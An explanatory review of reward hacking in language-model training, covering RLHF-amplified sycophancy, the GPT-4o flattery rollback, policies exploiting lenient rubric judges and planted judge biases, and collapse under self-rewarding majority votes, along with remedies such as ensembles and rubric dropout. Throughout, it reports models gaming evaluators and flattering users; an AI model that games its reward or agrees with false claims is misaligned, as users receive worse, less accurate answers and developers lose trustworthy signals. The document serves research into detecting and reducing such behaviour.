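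Correcting for length reduced the correlation between length and score in the older model from 0.61 to 0.07. The five models' average accuracy on a broad test fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models picked the best of 64 answers to maths questions, the correction raised accuracy slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Sycophancy is harder to remove because users are often right, so a correction that makes the model ignore their views also makes it ignore correct ones. The test included only questions that the preference model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion, so the model's failures were not simply due to gaps in knowledge.

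Fein and colleagues measured the bias towards style by calculating how probable each text was under one language model compared with a panel of others. This relative probability's correlation with the preference score averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. A policy whose style matches one of those models could therefore start with an unearned advantage.

Most of these tests used questions with known answers, where length and correctness are easy to separate. In a story, extra length may be padding or the best part. Fein and colleagues also didn't train policies on the corrected models, so it's unclear whether those policies would have exploited other errors.

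### How preference training amplifies sycophancy

A biased score affects a policy only through the responses it makes more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this increases agreement with false claims. The known ideal solution to training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each response by e^(score/β), where β is the size of the penalty, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

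Suppose a user states something false, the reference model agrees 30% of the time, and the preference model scores every agreeing response 0.2 higher than every correcting one. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/β). Agreement rises to 34% at β = 1 and to 76% at β = 0.1, with the same bias in the preference model.

If the reference model never agrees with the false claim, training has no agreeing responses to amplify. If scores vary among agreeing responses and among correcting ones, the ideal policy becomes more sycophantic when the average of e^(score/β) is higher for the agreeing responses. When the penalty is large, this is nearly the same as comparing average scores. When it is small, a few agreeing responses with exceptionally high scores can be enough to make the policy more sycophantic.

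Shapira and colleagues then trace the difference in scores back to the people who compared responses. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one matter. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits people's choices, agreement gets the higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of choosing it are positive. The average score can therefore favour correction even when people choose agreement more often. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, because its false claim is dangerous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the learned score slightly favours correction.

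Preference scores often favour agreement with the user. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public preference models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n selection made a model more sycophantic on those prompts as n grew, and less sycophantic on the rest, so the overall effect of optimisation depends on which prompts a developer uses and how large the score differences are. In a separate comparison across all prompts, the model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

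They propose deducting points for agreement when the user's claim is false. In the example above, a deduction of 0.2 would cancel the bias exactly. They prove that the smallest sufficient deduction changes the trained policy as little as possible while keeping sycophancy at its original level. The proof assumes a reliable detector of agreement, which they did not build or test in training. The detector would become part of the reward, so a policy could exploit its mistakes through hints or selective framing.

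*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because asking people which response is better does not separate better answers from more agreeable ones. This is too strong as a general rule, although more answers to the same question from the same kind of rater may reproduce the same bias. On most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, the learned scores favoured correction, and the models that Fein and colleagues tested supported wrong suggestions at rates from 24% to 63%. Preference data and training choices evidently affect sycophancy, even if nobody has yet reduced the rate to zero.

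### Habits that reached users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

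Automated evaluations of the update were generally positive before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It completed the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

The user trial and the new reward both relied on users' reactions, so flattery could improve the results of both. Thumbs ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophancy than independent ones, because people who hold a false belief may rate a reply highly because it agrees with them. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with this conjecture but does not confirm it. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no experiment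 that removed only the thumbs ratings.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and grew further in later models. The company traced much of this use to "Nerdy", an optional personality with a playful style. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the rate of mentions per response was about 78 times higher with Nerdy than without it.

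Developers compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions of the creatures increased under those instructions, they also increased by nearly the same proportion when the instructions were absent. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to outputs without the instructions. It also found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which showed a further increase even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

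OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins. It did not disclose what kind of evaluator produced the Nerdy reward, so the evaluator may not have been a preference model in the strict sense. The pattern still resembles the spread of "Okay" and "galactic".

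### Repairing the evaluator

Baldo and colleagues tried to repair the preference model by retraining it, using the list of the counselling policy's exploits that Dynalize had produced and the thousands of replies that showed them. They added about 15,000 new pairs of replies to the original 30,000 or so examples. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt. The preferred reply triggered no penalties and had an original preference score above the 75th percentile, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty.

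The retrained model's accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When a new policy was trained on its scores, MindEval again rose and then fell while the preference score kept rising. Baldo and colleagues describe the new exploits as mostly different. The proposer now found curt replies such as "Night." and routine praise for the client's "really useful" remarks. But some old faults returned, including stacked questions and long restatements of what the client had said.

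The curt replies may be an overcorrection, since many of the original penalties concerned wordiness. The researchers also required every preferred reply to score well under the old preference model, so the pairs could pass on any of its errors that the penalties had missed. The experiment is discouraging for developers who hope to make an evaluator safe by listing its faults and training them away once, though it doesn't show that retraining always fails.

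Wolf and colleagues found more encouraging results when they repeatedly retrained preference models on updated feedback in a controlled benchmark. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the models came closer to the benchmark's true preferences, although later rounds helped less. Unlike the counselling experiment, theirs could use new judgements of the policy's latest responses to retrain the preference model again. A developer who works with psychologists would have to pay for new judgements each time.

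Test accuracy is a poor guide to whether a repair has worked. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that a preference model's accuracy on test pairs may not predict how useful it is for selecting responses or for training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds and made five preference models from each copy. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but when two models from different copies each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

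Such disagreement is a reason to average the scores of several models, known as an ensemble. Suppose each model's error has a shared part and an individual part, both with a variance of 1. One model then has an error variance of 2, while the average of five has 1 + 1/5 = 1.2. If quality also has a variance of 1 and everything follows a normal distribution, the share of an above-average score's excess over the mean that is expected to reflect quality rises from 33% to 45%. Adding more models cannot raise this share above 50%, because averaging does not reduce the shared error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also distinguishes disagreements, which averaging cancels, from common errors, which a policy can still exploit.

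Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five reward models resisted reward hacking better than single models, and worked best when their members had been pretrained separately. But the members still shared some errors, so policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts.

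Pretraining each model in an ensemble separately takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less because they put several scoring layers on one shared network, but they lose the diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Using different evaluators doesn't guarantee protection against reward hacking either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned to solve school maths problems from the combined judgements of several language models. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, but with extended training, accuracy still eventually fell as the reward rose.

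## How models exploit judges that mark against a rubric

A rubric should be harder to game than a single overall score because it states in advance what earns points. Developers can read each criterion and correct it. Baldo and colleagues' preference model gave scores without reasons, so they had to infer what it rewarded from patterns in the policy's outputs. If a rubric awards a point for including a comparison group, a plan without one should lose that point, however warm its tone.

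Rubrics make judges more accurate on average. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a commercial model picks the better of two responses on ten benchmarks. Its accuracy averaged 64.9% without a rubric and 71.3% when another model supplied one for each prompt. Almost half of the gain came from one benchmark of precise instruction-following, and on one benchmark of ordinary chat the rubrics lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 79.6%. These benchmarks use fixed responses, so they don't test whether a judge stays accurate during training, which keeps moving the policy towards whatever the judge accepts.

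A rubric score can mislead because the judge misapplies the rubric, for example by giving a plan credit for a comparison group it never mentions. It can also mislead because the rubric omits something important, such as whether the plan's facts are true. A better judge will make fewer marking mistakes, but it cannot supply a missing criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

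### Measuring the judge's mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a public collection. For each subject, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same.

A panel of three held-out frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same responses against the same rubrics as the training judge, so any difference in marks came from the judging. Before training, the judge GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its mistakes were too lenient. In science, it wrongly gave credit on 19.8% of criteria and wrongly withheld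 it on 4.4%.

To see what a policy was learning from these mistakes, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and looked only at criteria that the training judge had begun to credit in between. The exploitation rate is

weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Here is an invented example, using a plan for the school-day study:

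| Criterion | Weight | Credited at the last checkpoint | Credited now | Panel models that accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the pupils with others whose start time stays the same | 1.0 | No | Yes | 3 |
| States in advance which results would count as an improvement | 0.7 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Gives a timetable | 0.3 | No | Yes | 1 |
| Names the exams it will use | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | 0 |

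The judge newly credits the first three criteria, which have a total weight of 2.0. The whole panel rejects only the one about stating results in advance, so the exploitation rate is 0.7 / 2.0, or 35%. The timetable criterion doesn't count as a mistake because one panel model accepts it. The criterion about exams doesn't count at all because the judge already credited it at the last checkpoint.

Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters were trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

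Mahmoud and colleagues describe these rates as lower bounds, because a mistake counts only if the panel is unanimous. That holds only if the panel's unanimous rejections are usually right. The panel models were compared with human experts on about 3,200 expert verdicts per subject, and scored 79 to 81 on a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. The strong training judge scored 80 and the weak one 75 to 76. Since the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, some of its apparent mistakes may be the panel's.

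The share of new credits that are wrong can also rise because real improvements are running out. The panel's score for the medical policy trained with the weak judge climbed from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then levelled off. Once a policy stops improving, many of its new credits will come from chance changes in wording that the judge accepts, so the wrong ones can make up a larger share even if their number does not rise.

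Results on HealthBench suggest that the weak judge eventually made the policy worse. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so these figures don't show how much results vary by chance. They also propose a warning sign that takes less compute, the self-internalization gap, which is calculated from the policy's own probabilities.

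### Three kinds of marking error

The four main runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel did not. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each case, and a second model sorted the explanations into categories. The examples in this table are invented.

| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | Names a comparison group and explains why it is suitable | A plan that names the group but gives no explanation |
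| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Says that the results will be published whatever they show | A plan that promises to be "fully transparent" |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Measures exam results | A plan that measures attendance |

Errors on compound criteria were common, even though the judge's instructions were to refuse credit if any part was missing. Rubric writers could avoid some of these errors by splitting the criteria, but a response could then earn points for one part without the others.

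The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits of marking against a rubric. The similarity could also come partly from using the same two models to explain and classify every case.

### When the rubric leaves something out

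Even a judge that makes no mistakes can mark only what the rubric lists. To test whether this matters, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel models compare two sets of responses to 500 prompts, one from the medical policy trained with the strong judge and one from the base model (the policy before training). The panel models compared them with the rubric and again without it.

With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the base model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

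| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges without a rubric still had a prompt that defined the first five qualities in the table. They also had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The experiment therefore compares two marking schemes, and no doctors or patients chose between the responses. But it is hard to call accuracy and relevance arbitrary preferences in medical advice, and the trained model did worse on both.

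The reversal was weaker on HealthBench prompts. The trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and judges without a rubric preferred the base model on 57% of the prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happens because the rubrics list far more things to include than to avoid. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the judge to check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%.

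*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a medical rubric from the same collection. The prompt asks only for the typical age range of children who get nursemaid's elbow, a joint injury. Two of the 16 criteria ask for a brief answer that keeps to the age range. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and two technical names for the injury, each used at least twice. A policy can earn most of the points by failing the two criteria for brevity and meeting the rest.

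The evidence for this cause is correlational. During training, the medical policy went from meeting 27.6% of presence criteria to 42.5%, while the share it met of criteria about errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Among checkpoints answering the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to give longer responses (a correlation of 0.53) and make more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of incorrect claims was not higher, so the extra errors seem to come mostly from making more claims.

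All of these quantities changed together during training, so the correlations can't show that the balance of the rubric caused the decline. A direct test would be to train policies on rubrics with different balances. The policy had trained on the RubricHub rubrics in both cases, so the weaker reversal on HealthBench, where presence criteria carry only 76.1% of the weight, doesn't test this. Judges that never used HealthBench's criteria were also less critical of the trained model, and the balance of those criteria can't explain that.

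### Changing only how the marks add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports an experiment that changes one possible cause at a time. Qwen3-4B was trained on medical prompts with a weighted sum of criteria as the reward, so meeting easy criteria could make up for missing a critical one. The model was tested on coverage, which is the usual HealthBench score, and on appropriateness, which uses separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the response clearly states an emergency referral. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

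In one case the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

The incentive to name items without analysing them was visible before any training. The experimenters edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming one more concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, which is no more than the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

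They then grouped the criteria and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. Suppose a group has three criteria, each with a weight of 1. The policy meets the critical criterion 10% of the time, one easy criterion 90% of the time, and the other easy criterion never. If it learns to meet that last criterion every time, its reward under a weighted sum rises by 1 point. Under grouping, if the criteria are independent, its reward rises by only 3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27 points on average, because the response usually still fails the critical criterion.

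| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The weighted sum, the plain groups and the overall mark all use the same wording for the criteria, so part of the damage must come from how the marks are combined. Length alone explains little of the damage. A KL penalty with β = 0.04 restored appropriateness, but only by keeping the policy close to the untrained model, which also removed the gain in coverage.

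Even under the best reward, more than half of the loss in appropriateness remained. Credit still adds up across groups, so extra material still raises the score, and the policy trained on the rewritten groups wrote about 9,800 characters per answer, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. The result is therefore consistent with Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that rubrics fail to penalise unlisted faults.

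The damage also depends on the task. When the reward was a weighted sum of the rubric's criteria, appropriateness on criteria kept out of training fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, combining the original criteria differently recovered at most 3.2 points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not establish why writing improved, but suggests that policies trained on writing may work new material into the text instead of appending it.

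### Planting a known bias in a judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by adding a bias of their own. In their environment, called CHERRL, one judge marks the response against its rubric, and this "clean" score stands in for quality. A second judge checks for one chosen feature and returns 1 if it is present and 0 if not. The training reward is

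clean score + 0.5 × feature present

The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself, and a specific format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two tasks, following detailed instructions and answering HealthBench's medical questions, for eight settings in total. They measured the gap between the training reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature. They placed the onset of hacking at the first step where both measures had passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset step.

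Hacking appeared in six settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. Wang and colleagues explain the differences by how often each feature accompanied good responses early in training. They measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, counting a response as good if its clean score exceeded 0.5. For example, if 10% of good responses and 20% of the others contain self-praise, the odds are 1/9 and 1/4, and the odds ratio is (1/9) / (1/4), or 0.44. A value below 1 means the feature is less common in good responses than in the others.

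| Task | Feature rewarded | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

If a feature often accompanies good responses, training on quality also makes that feature more common, so the policy receives the bonus more often. If the feature mostly accompanies poor responses, the clean score works against the bonus. Within each task, a higher odds ratio always went with an earlier onset. This pattern held with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, although a larger bonus tended to make the onset earlier.

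Blessings in the instruction task and the special format in the medical task produced no hacking. The researchers suspect the policy needed more training to find these features because they were so rare. Rarity might also explain some of the late onsets in the table, since the policy has few chances to earn a bonus for a feature that seldom appears in its sampled responses. Six onsets are too few to separate the effect of how common a feature is from the effect of how often it accompanies good work.

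Once hacking had begun, most features spread quickly, becoming at least 40 percentage points more common over the next 100 steps. The exception was the format, which in the instruction task took about 140 steps to go from 20% of responses to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. When told to produce each feature, the untrained model succeeded at least 95% of the time with the other three but only 66% with the format. Patterns that are hard to produce may therefore spread more slowly, though only one feature in one task supports this.

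The planted biases also affected HealthBench scores. Training on the clean score raised the model from 42.8 to 47.4. Adding the bonus for particular words left it at 44.4, the bonus for blessings at 43.2 and the bonus for self-praise at 36.1. If HealthBench stands in for the true reward, only self-praise meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, since the other two policies still beat the model before training. All three policies, though, learned a useless habit and scored lower than the one trained on the clean score.

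CHERRL simplifies the problem by using one bias at a time and an all-or-nothing bonus, whereas a real judge may slightly favour many features. The clean judge can also have unmeasured biases. Wang and colleagues also use the known onsets to test an automated detection agent.

### Stronger judges, negative criteria and changing rubrics

Training with a stronger judge reduces the loss of quality but doesn't eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality, rated without a rubric, fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively, and the policy trained with the strong judge still beat its base model in only 37.6% of comparisons. A stronger judge can also be expensive, because it has to mark every response in training. Yang and colleagues used a stronger model only for periodic tests because it cost 20 times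 as much per token as their training judge.

Negative criteria address faults that a rubric would otherwise omit, which a better judge cannot do. One example is the failure clauses in the last row of the aggregation table. Each clause cancels all the credit for a group of criteria under a specified condition, such as delaying urgent care. In the editing test, adding a needless high-risk medical test raised the weighted-sum reward by 0.3 points but lowered the reward with failure clauses by 5.8 points.

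The effect after training was much smaller. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. Whoever writes a negative criterion also has to anticipate the fault. Mahmoud and colleagues list targeted negative criteria as a next step but did not test them.

Developers can instead change the rubric as new faults appear. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes using the policy's errors to revise the criteria and their weights during training, while *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing defects in the rubric before training starts. Dynalize is similar but adds its penalties to a preference score instead of a rubric.

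### Rubric dropout

Yang and colleagues propose rubric dropout, which leaves the rubric as written but removes a random share of its criteria from the reward at each step, keeping at least three. All responses to the same prompt get marks on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are still comparable.

Randomly dropping criteria doesn't change, on average, which responses the reward favours. Suppose one response leads its group by four points on a single criterion with a weight of 4, and another leads by four points across four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both lead by two points on average. But the first response's lead is always either 4 or 0, while the second's is between 1 and 3 about 88% of the time. This noise may slow broad improvement less than it slows the learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion. The researchers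 offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on RubricHub prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a held-out evaluator on different prompts and rubrics. This table shows its average scores late in training, over steps 400 to 600:

| Subject and policy size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
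| Medicine, 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered the late score in these runs, and the gains were larger in science than in medicine. The best share of criteria to drop varied with no clear pattern. In further medical runs with the largest policy, dropping 60% gave a score of 27.7, slightly worse than no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. A method that gives more weight to criteria on which responses differ scored lower still, at 27.0.

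Many rubrics contain near-duplicates, like the criteria about age in the nursemaid's elbow rubric. If ordinary dropout removes each criterion with a 50% chance, it removes both of two criteria that reward the same thing only 25% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or removes each group as a whole, which raises that chance to 50%. Late in training, it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout.

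Almost all of these figures come from single training runs, and the one setting that was repeated gave quite different scores. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with 50% dropout. One run scored 26.2, which produced the largest medical gain in the table, and the other scored 23.1, about the same as no dropout. The 2.8-point advantage for block dropout comes from comparing one block-dropout run of this policy with the weaker of these two runs. The other block-dropout run scored 1.1 points below the stronger one. The 7-point gain in science is much larger than these differences, but nobody has repeated it.

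Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Without dropout, the largest policy model trained on science peaked at 67.5 and then lost 21.5 points by step 600. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8 and lost 16.4 points by the same step. Stopping the no-dropout run at its peak would have produced a much better model (67.5) than training with dropout to step 600 (53.4).

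## When a model grades its own reasoning and plans

In the medical and science experiments, training with a stronger judge did less damage. The developer of the most capable model has no stronger judge, and experts are too expensive to mark every response in training. One alternative is to compute the reward from the policy's own outputs or judgements. The policy is the weakest kind of evaluator, because if it misunderstands a problem when answering it, it will often misunderstand it in the same way when grading the answer.

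### Three rewards a model can compute for itself

In **majority agreement**, the policy answers the same question several times, and a program extracts the final answers. Every response that ends in the most common answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The method relies on the tendency of repeated answers to be right more often than answers the model reaches only once.

Confidence rewards are higher for responses that the policy itself considers probable. The log-probability reward in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* is the sum of the log probabilities of a response's tokens. A three-token response with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 gets about −1.02, while one with 0.9 for every token gets a higher reward, about −0.32. Researchers have also tested a related reward called self-certainty, and another that favours low entropy, meaning that the policy puts little probability on alternative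 answers.

**Self-graded rubrics.** A copy of the policy checks a response against a list of criteria, and the reward is the share of criteria it marks as satisfied. The copy has the policy's weaknesses, but the rubric can give it information the policy lacked when writing the response.

### A shared mistake in eight answers

Suppose the right answer to a maths question is 12. The policy writes eight solutions, and five of them make the same mistake and end in 18.

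| Final answer | Responses | Majority reward | Advantage | Advantage with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (wrong) | 5 | 1 | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| 12 (right) | 2 | 0 | −0.625 | +0.75 |
| 15 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | −0.625 | −0.25 |

The mean majority reward is 5/8, or 0.625. The update makes 18 more likely and 12 less likely, so 18 is even more likely to win the next vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states as a proposition that training on a majority reward pushes the probability of the policy's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

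A KL penalty offers little protection at the usual settings. As long as 18 keeps winning, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of 18 by e^(1/β). This would raise its share from 62.5% to 82% at β = 1, and to almost exactly 100% at β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*.

Taking more samples doesn't correct the mistake either. Suppose a policy gives one of two answers and is wrong 60% of the time. The wrong answer wins a majority vote of 9 samples about 73% of the time and a vote of 65 samples about 95% of the time. A larger vote more reliably picks the policy's most likely answer, which helps only when that answer is right.

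The policy can also get the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question. If it always answers "18", every vote is unanimous and every response gets a reward of 1. All the advantages are then zero, so the reward no longer changes the policy. If one response in eight gives a different answer, even the right one, its advantage is −0.875 and training makes that answer less likely. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Don't Peek at the Answer* that this collapsed state is stable in a simplified model of GRPO. They also explain that an answer can spread to unrelated questions because the same weights produce every answer, so an update that favours 18 on one prompt can make it slightly more likely on others.

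### How long the gains last

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested the majority reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model trained extensively on mathematics. They drew 32 solutions to each problem and ran separate experiments on three collections of problems. They measured accuracy on other competition problems.

Training on majority votes roughly doubled the model's accuracy at its peak with each collection. With two of them, the peak matched the one from training on the true answers. With the third, DAPO, which contains about 17,400 harder problems, test accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final level reached with true answers, then collapsed. As accuracy fell, the reward and the KL divergence both jumped. The policy had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of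 the question. A similar collapse occurred on an easier collection after more than two passes through the data.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, with true answers. Stopping when accuracy on these problems peaked also gave nearly the best results on the other tests.
- **Fixing the labels.** The original model voted on every problem once, and training used those votes throughout. Training was much more stable and accuracy was similar.
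- **Using easier problems.** They kept the third of DAPO on which the original model was most often right, or on which its answers agreed most. Neither version collapsed during three passes through the data.

Fixed labels can still be wrong, but they differ between problems and don't change with the policy, so a model no longer earns full reward by giving the same answer to everything. Results from Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also suggest that fixed errors do less damage than votes that change with the policy. When they replaced true answers with the model's most common wrong answer, Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science even with 70% of the labels corrupted.

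When Rahman and colleagues switched to majority votes from the changing policy, only a maths-specialised Qwen model improved. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved temporarily in science, then collapsed after 500 steps. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Ye and colleagues found large gains from self-certainty when they saved the best checkpoint, with one model's average rising from 29.5% to 41.0%, but continued training also led to collapse.

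The theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* guarantees that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor starting model, but the guarantee concerns the policy's confidence in its responses. The theory counts an update as a failure when the policy gives its own most likely response a probability of 50% or less, so a policy that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time would count as a success. The guarantee implies greater accuracy only if the policy's most likely responses are already good.

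Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report more lasting gains in *TTRL* from test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions without their answers. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions to choose the majority answer, and training uses 32 of them. On the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2%, or from about 4 correct answers to 12. Its accuracy rose from 35.6% to 68.1% on AMC, another competition test, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on the science test GPQA-Diamond.

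Zuo and colleagues also found that training could make a policy more accurate than its original majority vote. As the policy's solutions improved, so did the votes used to reward it. The same feedback that entrenches a shared mistake can therefore improve accuracy when correct answers are already common enough to win the vote.

Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse in accuracy when they trained on the 2024 AIME questions either. They suggest that with so few questions, the policy soon settles on one answer to each. The votes become unanimous, the advantages vanish, and training effectively stops. With a large collection, the policy still gives conflicting answers to some questions, so the pressure towards giving the same answer to every question continues.

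A stable average can also hide losses on individual questions. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that training improved a small maths model on some AMC problems but worsened it on others. It attributes the losses to repeated rewards for wrong majority answers. Wu, Tan and colleagues report in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions to complex reasoning tasks are often in the minority. If so, the majority reward is least reliable on complex problems, where developers most need help.

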